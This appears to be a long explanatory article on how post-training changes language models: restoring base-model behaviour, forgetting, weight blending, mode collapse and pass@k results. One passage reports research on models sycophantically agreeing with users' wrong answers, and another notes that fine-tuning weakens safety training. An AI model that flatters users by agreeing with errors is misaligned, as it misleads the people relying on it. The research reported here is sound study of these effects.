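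Morris wrote that he had "recovered the base model's *distribution* with some error". He does not claim to have recovered the original weights, and his method couldn't have done so, because the adapter left most of the model's layers exactly as OpenAI released them. His claim about the distribution is plausible, but outsiders can't measure the error because OpenAI has not released the base model.

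Even a perfectly restored base model might not write in many voices if it was trained on text from other language models. Critics predicted in VentureBeat that gpt-oss would be weak at creative writing because its training data seemed to be largely synthetic. The style benchmark similarly suggests that davinci-002 did well partly because it was the last tested model trained without text from earlier language models.

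### Testing the method where the base model is public

Meta and Alibaba have published both base and instruct versions of many Llama and Qwen models, so a researcher could apply Morris's recipe to the instruct version and compare the result with the real base. Morris planned to try his method on instruct models such as Qwen's, according to VentureBeat, but no results from that comparison seem to be public. The studies below compare base and instruct versions of these model families in other ways, and none scores a restored model against its true base. A good test would use several measures, because a restored model could do well on one and badly on another.

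**Loss on held-out text.** The researcher gives the base, instruct and restored models the same unseen text and measures how well each predicts it. Web pages are a reasonable choice. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating base models, points out that they usually make up a large part of the pretraining data. If the base model's loss is 2.5 bits per token, the instruct model's is 3.1 and the restored model's is 2.6, the restored model has recovered 0.5 bits of the 0.6-bit gap, or 83%.

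This score can overstate how much base-model behaviour the adapter has restored, because the adapter was trained on web text. The restored model might even predict web pages better than the real base model while behaving less like it. The test set should therefore also include books, code and older forum posts. As a control, the researcher can train an adapter in the same way on the real base model. Any improvement in that model comes from learning about FineWeb, since it has no post-training to reverse.

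**KL divergence from the real base.** Loss depends only on the probability that a model gives to the token that actually came next. KL divergence compares the whole distribution. The researcher runs both models on the same text, calculates the divergence at each position with the base as the new distribution and the other model as the old one, and averages the results. Here is an invented position with three possible tokens:

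| | Token A | Token B | Token C | KL divergence from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| Instruct | 97% | 2% | 1% | 1.09 bits |
| Restored | 70% | 22% | 8% | 0.03 bits |

The restored model is about 97% of the way from the post-trained model back to the base model. All three models rank the tokens in the same order, so comparing only their top-ranked tokens would show no difference.

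To measure calibration, the researcher gives the models questions with known answers and groups the questions by how confident each model was. For example, a model might be 90% confident on 60 questions and get 45 right (75%), and 60% confident on another 40 and get 24 right (60%). Its error is 15 points on the first group and zero on the second, so its weighted average error is 9 points. The restored model should match the real base model's error, which may not be zero.

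To test variety, the researcher has each model continue openings from many genres several times, then compares the spread of styles with that of the human originals and the base model's continuations. A restored model that continues every opening as a fluent web article has regained the ability to continue text freely, but not the base model's range of voices.

The last step is to count how many memorised passages each of the three models can reproduce, and how often each writes like an assistant when given a plain-text prompt. The base model's rate of assistant-like writing is the baseline for the other two.

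### The case that post-training changes little

Morris's idea depends on post-training being a shallow change. The best-known evidence for this comes from Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had the chat version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 questions, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token.

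On average, the chat model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The researchers called a position "shifted" if the base model ranked the chat model's token below third. They reported that 5% to 7% of positions were shifted across three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, slightly less than the 7.8% implied by those averages. Shifted tokens mostly concerned style or safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". Factual words, such as the name of a dog breed, were usually the base model's first choice too.

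The difference, measured by both KL divergence and rank, was largest in the first few tokens and shrank as the answer went on. Lin and colleagues then gave base models a system prompt and three carefully written example answers. With these, strong base models matched or beat their developers' post-trained versions on the researchers' test of 1,000 instructions.

This is good evidence that the chat model's knowledge came from pretraining. It is weaker evidence that the two models are nearly the same, because a few shifted tokens can make a whole answer very unlikely under the base model. A 200-token answer with 6% of its tokens shifted has 12 shifted tokens. If the base model gives each of them a 5% chance, the chance that it produces all 12 is 0.05¹², less than one in a thousand trillion.

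Comparing ranks also misses changes in confidence. In the invented example above, the instruct model raised the top token's probability from 60% to 97%. That would damage both calibration and variety, but Lin and colleagues' method would count the position as unshifted. Every position also came from an assistant's answer, and a base model given half of that answer would be likely to continue in the same style. The experiment therefore doesn't show how closely a chat model follows its base on a novel or a forum thread, which someone restoring base-model behaviour needs to know.

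In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues found other ways to turn a base model into something like an assistant with very little change. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,030 good answers with the questions removed. The resulting model won 43% of comparisons against one trained on both questions and answers, while the base model without fine-tuning won 2.4%. A model fine-tuned only on poems won 24% and could still write a recipe or a biography when asked.

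Adjusting the base model's output with three handwritten rules achieved 24% even without training. One rule slowly raised the chance of ending the answer, another discouraged repetition, and the third changed the probabilities of 15 tokens, such as "I" and "should". The base model already seemed able to match answers to instructions. It gave the right answer a higher probability than another question's answer 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the instruction-tuned model.

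These experiments used light training on an older model. A modern reasoning model goes through far more training, so we can't infer from the small change Hewitt and colleagues found how much there is to undo in gpt-oss. But *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for one behaviour in a fully post-trained model. It examines why Llama-3.1-8B agrees with users who state a wrong answer. The attention heads involved already had this effect in the base model, and post-training strengthened it. The ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 in the instruct model. An adapter could in principle reverse this increase.

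### Reversion towards pretraining

If post-training changes a model only shallowly, further training might undo the change quickly. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that language models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour, a property they call elasticity.

Ji and colleagues treat a model as a way of compressing its training data. A model with limited capacity does best overall by fitting the largest dataset most closely. When a small new dataset disturbs the model, the fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that older dataset's size. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same pull.

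Instella's post-training used about 2.9 million worked examples. If these averaged 500 tokens, the pretraining text was about 5,000 times larger, and by this theory a small disturbance would damage the fit to the examples about 5,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining text. But the theorem assumes the model trained on all the data together. Real training goes in stages, and the latest stage usually has more influence than its size would suggest, so this ratio is only a rough guide.

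In the first of two tests of this idea, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned base models on instruction or safety data and saved copies along the way. They then trained an earlier copy on a later copy's answers (forward) and the later copy on the earlier one's (backward). The backward step had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama-2-7B on a set of general instructions, one backward step had a loss of 0.159, compared with 0.202 for the matching forward step. Some of the other differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 compared with 0.1721.

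The second experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models that had seen more of the first set lost the behaviour it taught faster at first, and then the decline slowed. Larger models and models with more pretraining also lost it faster. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) has since used the theory to explain why fine-tuning weakens safety training, and extended it to single training examples.

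The results fit Morris's experience, but Ji and colleagues didn't test his method. Training a model on negative reviews pushes it towards writing them, which may take it past its original behaviour instead of back to it. They measured tone and safety, and did not check whether the model had become more like its base on ordinary text. They also acknowledge that they haven't tested elasticity across all of pretraining and post-training.

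### What post-training seems to lose

A small adapter cannot restore anything that post-training has erased from the weights. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) looks for such losses question by question, because a model that forgets one fact and learns another can keep the same average score. It counts a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before a stage of training and wrongly afterwards, and as a gain if the reverse happened.

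Lucky guesses inflate both counts, so the researchers subtracted the number of changes expected from guessing. With k answer options, the expected forgetting from chance alone is

(error rate before / (k − 1)) × error rate after

Suppose a model gets 70% of four-option questions right before training and 65% after, and 15% of the questions go from right to wrong. Chance accounts for (0.30 / 3) × 0.35, or 3.5 percentage points, which leaves 11.5 points of forgetting.

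The table gives the adjusted figures for three post-trained models, each compared with its base. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model built from the same base as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

| Category | Llama-3.1-8B instruct: forgotten | gained | Qwen2.5-32B instruct: forgotten | gained | QwQ-32B: forgotten | gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 6.9% | 11.2% | 3.7% | 7.5% | 3.2% | 8.9% |
| Culture | 25.3% | 3.9% | 15.2% | 3.0% | 15.7% | 2.9% |
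| Logic | 10.9% | 17.0% | 4.6% | 9.0% | 2.8% | 11.8% |
| Knowledge | 20.6% | 10.8% | 15.3% | 7.7% | 13.2% | 9.0% |
| Language | 10.4% | 8.9% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 7.9% | 9.7% |
| Liberal arts | 7.6% | 9.8% | 5.3% | 4.6% | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| Mathematics | 7.3% | 19.3% | 4.5% | 15.9% | 1.5% | 22.5% |
| Science and technology | 5.9% | 15.1% | 4.4% | 9.5% | 2.2% | 13.8% |
| Total | 10.8% | 11.4% | 6.7% | 8.2% | 5.4% | 10.3% |

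Llama's overall forgetting and gains nearly cancel out, even though about one question in nine went from right to wrong. Larger Qwen2.5 instruct models forgot somewhat less overall, from 8.5% at 3 billion parameters to 6.7% at 32 billion, but the 32-billion-parameter model forgot more than the smallest one in both culture and knowledge.

The names of the two categories with the worst losses, "culture" and "knowledge", only loosely describe their tasks. "Culture" consists of two tasks, judging whether statements about sport are plausible and recommending films. Llama's 25% loss in that category is a drop in performance on those tasks, not a measure of how much general cultural knowledge was lost. "Knowledge" covers general facts, but also counting objects and answering questions about a text.

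Some of the forgetting may also be an elicitation gap. Harmon and colleagues gave the base models worked examples in the prompt, while the post-trained models got instructions and usually a chat template. In some cases, a model answered in the wrong form, such as giving a number instead of the letter beside it. One mathematics model appeared to forget 21% overall, mainly because it ignored the instructions and sometimes produced random text in several languages. The researchers acknowledge that their measure may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge that is still there.

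Random sampling probably explains little of the loss, at least in the large models. INTELLECT-2, which further training had barely changed from QwQ-32B, showed only 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% gains. Changes of 15% are much larger.

These findings are consistent with the token analysis, because two models can agree on most tokens and still give different answers to one question in ten. Changing a single token can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A researcher could test whether the forgotten answers are really gone by applying Morris's method to the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, then asking the questions it no longer answers correctly with the prompts that worked for the base model. Any answers that came back would have been in the weights all along, provided the adapter's training text didn't contain them. Until someone runs this test, the evidence supports the view that post-training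 leaves most knowledge in place, but it doesn't rule out the loss of many individual facts.

### Blending base and instruct weights

People who have both sets of weights can choose a point between them. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, studied a method called partial adaptation, which needs no training:

blended weights = base weights + λ × (instruct weights − base weights)

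Setting λ = 0 gives the base model, and λ = 1 gives the instruct model. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.54 in the instruct model, λ = 0.5 gives 0.52.

They tried nine values of λ on each of 18 open models, using 21 datasets of traditional language tasks, such as classifying texts and extracting answers from documents. Each prompt included worked examples. They also measured how often each model's answers to open-ended questions beat those of an older GPT-4 model, as judged by GPT-4o.

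| Model | Base score | Instruct score | Best blend | λ of best blend | Change in win rate compared with instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 2/8 | −16.6 points |
| Llama-3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 4/8 | −15.8 points |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 5/8 | −5.6 points |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 5/8 | −0.9 points |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 67.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 0 | not measured |

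None of the 18 models did best with its full instruction training, and in 17 a blend beat both originals. The gains are modest, at most 2.5 points over the better original. İrsoy and colleagues chose each λ on the same benchmark they report, so the smallest gains may be due to chance. Blending can also make open-ended answers much worse, depending on λ. With Llama-2 70B at a λ of 5/8, the score on the language tasks rose by a relative 5.9%, while the win rate fell by no more than 1%.

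Harmon and colleagues found that mixing even a little of the earlier checkpoint into Qwen2.5-Coder-7B or OpenThinker3-7B, a model with heavy reasoning training, made the model worse. The blended OpenThinker3 often repeated words without reaching an answer. OpenThinker-7B, a lighter reasoning model, improved slightly. Harmon and colleagues suspect that heavy training had moved the weights too far from the earlier checkpoint for a mixture of the two to work well. Blending therefore seems most promising for ordinary instruct models, on tasks with short answers and examples in the prompt.

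The formula needs the base model's weights, so it can't restore a base model that is missing. It can produce a compromise, such as a model that follows instructions but keeps more of the base model's skill at learning from examples. Users of commercial models can't use it.

Users of gpt-oss-20b could try something similar with Morris's model in place of the missing base. Subtracting OpenAI's weights from his gives the change his adapter made, and adding half of that change to OpenAI's weights would blend the two models. Nobody seems to have published a test of this, but it would take little compute because it needs no training.

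## Mode collapse: measuring the loss of variety and finding its cause

A base model can continue the same opening in many ways, but a post-trained model often gives nearly the same answer every time, even when many others would be acceptable. Researchers call this mode collapse. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, here an answer or group of similar answers that the model gives often. Researchers had earlier used the term for image generators that kept producing the same few kinds of picture.

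### The early dispute over RLHF

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, brought the term into discussions of language models. Its author, who writes as janus, asked OpenAI's text-davinci-002 for a random integer between 0 and 100, and the answers concentrated on 97. janus suspected that RLHF was the cause. OpenAI had said little about how it trained the model, and it later emerged that the company had fine-tuned it on highly rated samples instead of using RLHF. janus added a correction to the post, but many readers went on connecting mode collapse with RLHF.

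*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a later post from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes the same test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. Its answers did not collapse to 97. The researchers then compared the models on four prompts, two from the original post and two that imitated a Python session and a command line. The base model's outputs were not consistently more varied than those of the other models. The researchers suggested that RLHF might even protect variety, because it usually includes a KL penalty for moving away from the base model, while supervised fine-tuning usually does not.

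This evidence is thin because four prompts about random numbers can't represent everything a model writes, and OpenAI's API returned only some of the token probabilities. The researchers also began with the wrong base model, davinci, and added the right one, code-davinci-002, after readers pointed out the mistake. Soon after the post, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that RLHF had made that model less well calibrated, with probabilities concentrated on fewer answers. The post gives good reason to doubt that RLHF is the only cause of mode collapse, but it doesn't rule RLHF out.

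One reader also objected that the variety of next tokens was the wrong thing to measure. In that reader's experience, text-davinci-003 wrote much less varied poetry than text-davinci-002, even if its next tokens looked varied. A model's stories can differ in every word and still be essentially the same, for example if they all end at a wedding party. The researcher replied that they had tried comparing the meaning of whole answers but gave up because the software showed large differences between similar texts.

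### Measuring wording, meaning and uncertainty

The simplest measures of variety are based on wording. Software counts the distinct words and short phrases in a set of answers and divides that count by the number expected if the writer had chosen words at random. This detects word-for-word repetition but misses a model that tells the same story in twenty different wordings.

To compare meaning, a second model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The average distance between pairs of embeddings measures variety. The Vendi score uses the similarities between embeddings to estimate how many different answers there are. If 16 stories consist of eight copies of one story and eight copies of an unrelated one, the score is 2. If 15 are identical and one is unrelated, the score is about 1.26, because the unrelated story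 is such a small share of the set. Both measures are only as reliable as the embeddings, which the Conjecture researcher had trouble with.

Two answers can also have similar embeddings even though they contradict each other, as "the tax is fair" and "the tax is unfair" might. Some researchers therefore use a classifier that judges whether one answer implies or contradicts another.

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a model's next choice. It is the sum of each option's probability times log₂(1 / probability). Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the branching factor, the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy. Four answers at 25% each have an entropy of 2 bits and a branching factor of 4. If one answer rises to 97% and the others fall to 1% each, the entropy drops to 0.24 bits and the branching factor to about 1.2.

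For longer texts, researchers average the entropy over the tokens. At 1 bit per token, the model is in effect choosing between two equally likely tokens, which over 50 tokens allows about 10¹⁵ different texts. These texts could still all have the same ending, such as a wedding party. The measured variety also depends on temperature. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 1, its branching factor is 1.38, but at temperature 0.5 it falls to 1.07.

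### How pass@k curves can cross

When a program can check the answers, pass@k shows whether the loss of variety has a practical cost. Suppose a base model solves every problem in a test 5% of the time. A tuned model solves 60% of the problems, each with a 60% chance per attempt, and never solves the rest. Their scores are:

| Attempts (k) | Base model: 1 − 0.95ᵏ | Tuned model: 0.6 × (1 − 0.4ᵏ) |
|---|---|---|
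| 1 | 5% | 36% |
| 4 | 19% | 58% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% |
| 18 | 60.3% | 60.0% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |

The tuned model is far better for someone who asks once, but the base model is better from 18 attempts onwards if the user has a way to recognise a correct answer.

Estimating pass@k from a limited number of samples takes some care. With n samples of which c are correct, the standard estimate is the chance that a random choice of k of them includes a correct one:

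1 − (ways to choose k of the n − c wrong samples) / (ways to choose k of all n samples)

If 2 of 10 samples are correct, the pass@5 estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed 20% into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives 67%, but this formula underestimates pass@5 on average.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of crossover in real models. It compares Qwen and Llama models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the starting models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at k =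 128.

A model can reach the right number by wrong reasoning, and more attempts mean more lucky guesses. So the researchers read the solutions to the hardest school word problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had 25 such problems and had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where it is very hard to pass the tests by guessing.

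During one training run, the average score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem the trained model could. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k.

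They also tested whether more randomness would be enough to close the gap, by raising a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so training had done more than increase the probability of tokens that were already most likely.

### Replies to the crossover result

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes the measure. It counts a success only when both the reasoning and the final answer are correct, and reports that RLVR then improves the score at every k. On this account, the base model catches up on mathematics partly by guessing. Yue and colleagues' reading of solutions suggested otherwise, but it covered only a few dozen problems. Guessing explains the programming results less well.

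A second objection is that RLVR does bring some problems within reach. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that a base model failed in all 256 attempts. A fair number became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but as training went on, more and more of the problems that had been solvable became unsolvable. Some of these gains and losses are probably due to luck. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail all 256 attempts 60% of the time, so a second test of the unchanged model would "gain" the problem 40% of the time. Retesting the base model would show how much of the change is due to training.

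Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, largely accept Yue and colleagues' finding and try to overcome the limit it describes. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce when a model fails every attempt at a problem, so they used 256 attempts per problem to find those at or just beyond the model's limit. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then ran reinforcement learning, and repeated the process three times. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the starting models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions came from outside the model, so this is better evidence for teaching than for elicitation. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems a model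 could solve without using a teacher's solutions.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) finds that RLVR improves the average problem at nearly every level of difficulty. The loss at large k, when the model gets many attempts at each problem, comes from 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve. On these, the trained model settles on one wrong answer and keeps repeating it, while other problems that were just as hard for the base model improve several-fold. In controlled runs on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts each, a model trained with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, fell behind its base model from about 200 attempts, while one trained with SFT stayed ahead throughout.

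So the crossover is real, but the invented example exaggerates it, because the tuned model in that example lost 40% of the problems. Someone who makes fewer than a hundred attempts will usually do better with the trained model. The lost problems matter most to people who use a reliable checker to search for rare solutions, for example in programming or formal mathematics.

### The distribution that training aims for

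Part of the cause lies in the usual objective of reinforcement learning, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. Write p₀(y) for the original probability of an answer y, p(y) for the new one, and R(y) for the reward. Training then tries to maximise

Σ p(y) R(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p₀(y))

while keeping the probabilities p(y) adding up to 1. (The logarithms here are natural ones.) *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the solution step by step. At the best solution, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total, so the derivative has to be the same for every answer:

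R(y) − β log(p(y) / p₀(y)) − β = constant

Solving for p(y) gives

log p(y) = log p₀(y) + R(y) / β + another constant

and so

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

For any two answers a and b, the constants cancel:

p(a) / p(b) = (p₀(a) / p₀(b)) × exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β)

Suppose two stories are equally likely at first, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. With β at 0.02, training multiplies the odds in its favour by exp(0.1 / 0.02) = e⁵, or about 148, so the better-scoring story ends up with 99.3% of the probability. With ten equally likely stories, one that scores 0.1 higher than the other nine ends up with 94%. A difference that small may reflect only noise in the scores or the raters' preference for familiar text, which researchers call typicality bias.

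GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025, published at ICLR 2026) that the objective's optimal solution often lacks variety. They note that developers commonly set β at 0.001. A reward difference of 0.1 then multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the lower-reward one by e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³. More data, more computing power or a better algorithm would only bring the model closer to this collapsed solution.

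Equal rewards cause a different problem. In mathematics, every correct answer usually earns 1, so the exponential term is 1, and the optimal trained model drops the wrong answers but keeps the original odds between any two correct ones. If the original model used one valid method 15 times as often as another, the trained model does too, whatever the value of β.

### Rescaling the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the rewards so that the best solution is varied. They set a threshold for a good answer and choose as an anchor, z, the good answer that the original model finds most likely. Every good answer then gets the reward

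R(z) + β × (log p₀(z) − log p₀(y))

and the rewards of the others stay the same. Take the two valid methods whose odds are 15 to 1. With β at 0.02, the rarer one gets a bonus of 0.02 × log 15, or about 0.054. In the formula for the odds, exp(0.054 / 0.02) comes to 15, which exactly cancels the original model's preference. Both methods end up equally likely.

They first tried this on a simple task that rewarded a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters for writing either 1 or 2. Under ordinary training, all but one of the runs settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already preferred. With the rescaled rewards, many runs learned to give the two numbers about equally often, and they were as likely to answer in the correct form as under ordinary training.

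The results on creative requests to a smaller Qwen model are less clear. The original model gave an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of answer. After ordinary GRPO training it gave 3.96, and with rescaled rewards 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the type of KL penalty. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the last is much of an improvement. Rescaling made the wording more varied, and a separate reward model scored the answers higher. But variety of meaning, measured with embeddings, was no better than with GRPO (0.186 and 0.193, compared with 0.193) and stayed below the original model's 0.220. In two drug-design tasks, the method found slightly more high-scoring molecules, but they were not clearly more varied.

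The method is simple to add to a training run, but it can't help someone who only has a chat window, because it works only during training and requires the original model's probabilities.

### Does the KL penalty cause collapse or prevent it?

Other researchers describe the KL penalty's role differently. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents mode collapse in the sense that every answer the original model could give keeps some probability, but a probability of one in 10⁴³ is zero in practice. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to the reward term and treats the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. The formula supports this view, since a smaller β lets the highest reward dominate. The title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper is a little misleading, because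 the penalty is too weak at the usual settings to stop the collapse but doesn't cause it.

*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) instead blames the direction in which developers usually measure KL divergence. The usual "reverse" version averages over the new model's answers, while the "forward" version averages over the original model's answers and so penalises dropping any of them. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the forward version can have a collapsed solution as well. They show that its best solution is

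p(y) = β p₀(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the two stories with rewards of 1 and 0.9 and β at 0.02, this gives 91% and 9%, compared with 99.3% and 0.7% for the reverse version. At a β of 0.001 it gives 99.5% and 0.5%. The direction clearly matters when rewards differ slightly, but it can't make up for a very small β. When rewards are equal it makes no difference at all, since both versions then keep the original odds.

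All these formulas describe where training would end if it reached the optimum, but real runs stop earlier. Yue and colleagues found that adding a penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is unexpected given the formula. Researchers have to measure variety during training to find out where a real model loses it.

### Following one model family through post-training

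Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did this with Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published the weights after each stage. They tested 13 versions of the model with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and contested questions of value. Each version answered every prompt 16 times at temperature 0.6. (The developers recommend 1.0 for the base model, so it may normally be even more varied than these tests suggest.)

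Three lines of models start from the same base:

- **Think** learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- **Instruct** started from the Think model after its SFT stage. It then learned from about 2.2 million examples without written-out reasoning, which came from a broader mixture of sources, before its own DPO and reinforcement learning.
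- **RL-Zero** went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table shows how much of the base model's variety of meaning each stage removed or restored, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62% | −38% |
| DPO | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss of variety happened during SFT, before any preference training or reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the two teachers, whose answers resemble each other. The Instruct line's second round of SFT restored some variety, since it started from a model that had already lost 62%, but DPO then removed much of that gain. DPO reduced variety by 4% in one line and 23% in the other, which counts against blaming any single method. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of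 the data, because the two lines also differed in their starting points and in whether they wrote out their reasoning. Both ended with about a third of the base model's variety, so broader data affected the timing of the loss more than its size.

RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's variety, even though its developers used no KL penalty, which in theory should allow the most complete collapse. One reason may be that the training hadn't changed the model very much. On school mathematics, the RL-Zero models got between 50% and 61% right on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. The reward also made a difference. Models rewarded for following format instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, and models rewarded for working code kept 88%.

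These losses hardly show in the wording. On story prompts, the Think line's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. By the Vendi score, the base model's 16 stories were equivalent to 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for the final models. Counting only distinct phrases would suggest that post-training made the stories more varied.

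### Turning off the reasoning

The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might have made their answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues prefilled an empty reasoning section so that the models had to answer at once. Accuracy fell by 18% on school mathematics and by 32% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but variety hardly changed at any stage of training. Stories became slightly more varied (by 0.046 on the scale where the Think line had lost 0.34), perhaps because the reasoning had supplied a standard plot outline.

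The narrowness is therefore in the weights, and a user can't remove it by switching to a direct-answer mode. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that fixing the problem requires more training, but their experiment doesn't show this because it tested only one change to how the models answer. Other prompts or sampling methods might work better.

### How much of the lost variety was wrong answers

A model that stops making mistakes becomes less varied, because there are usually more ways to be wrong than right. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a narrowing of the correct answers by measuring variety over all 16 answers and then over only the correct ones. Suppose training reduces the average distance between a base model's answers from 0.30 to 0.12, and the average distance between its correct answers from 0.20 to 0.11. Total variety has fallen by 0.18 and variety among correct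 answers by 0.09, so half of the loss comes from the correct answers narrowing and half from wrong answers disappearing.

| Test | Narrowing among correct answers | Wrong answers removed |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | 17% |
| Three mathematics tests | 57% to 64% | 36% to 43% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% | 62% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% | over 90% |

The split also depends on how variety is measured. By the measure in the table, almost all the variety lost on HumanEval came from incorrect programs. But the correct programs from the Think model were rather alike in structure when the researchers compared them.

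When a model's correct answers become less varied, users gain less from combining several attempts. In majority voting, the user samples many answers and takes the most common one. With 16 samples on school mathematics, this raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model had little room to improve there, but the same pattern appeared on algebra problems, where an RL-Zero model and a Think model with its reasoning turned off both scored about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

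On HumanEval, the Think model solved more problems than the Instruct model on the first try (87.7% against 81.2%), but the Instruct model solved more when each had 16 tries (98.2% against 95.7%).

### Telling harmful collapse from wanted consistency

A narrow set of answers is a fault only when the user needs variety. Someone who asks when a tax return is due wants the same date every time. A model that assigns a diagnosis a 70% probability should report that estimate in every run, not name a different disease in three runs out of ten. Before measuring anything, a tester therefore has to decide how varied good answers would be.

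Mode collapse is easiest to measure in random choices because the right distribution is known. In 1,000 requests for an integer from 0 to 100, each number should come up about ten times. If 97 comes up 500 times, the model has collapsed. Each 97 is an acceptable answer by itself, so a rater who sees one answer at a time could not notice the fault.

Stories have no answer key, so the tester must set a minimum standard of quality, discard the stories from both the base model and the tuned model that fall below it, and compare the variety of meaning in the rest. Stories from Karouzos and colleagues' final models won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model's. Someone who wants a single story is clearly better off with the final models, but a teacher who wants thirty different stories for a class may not be, because the number of kinds of story fell from 6.9 to 2.6.

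On contested questions, a measure of variety should count the different positions a model takes rather than the different ways it phrases them. The Think line lost 78% of its variety on one set of conversations about values. Its answers still contradicted one another fairly often, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected different points of view or just incoherence. Their measures also don't show which views have disappeared. To find out, a tester would have to list the main positions in advance and have people sort the answers into them.

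Consistent answers can also be wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, majority voting made every model less accurate because the most common answer was often the misconception.

For problems with checkable answers, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems the base model solved but the trained model did not, as well as the final score. Its evidence comes from one model family and two mathematics benchmarks, but the advice is sound for any test. For example, if the base model solves 120 of 200 problems at least once in 64 attempts each, and the trained model solves 126, the trained model may have gained 14 problems and lost 8.

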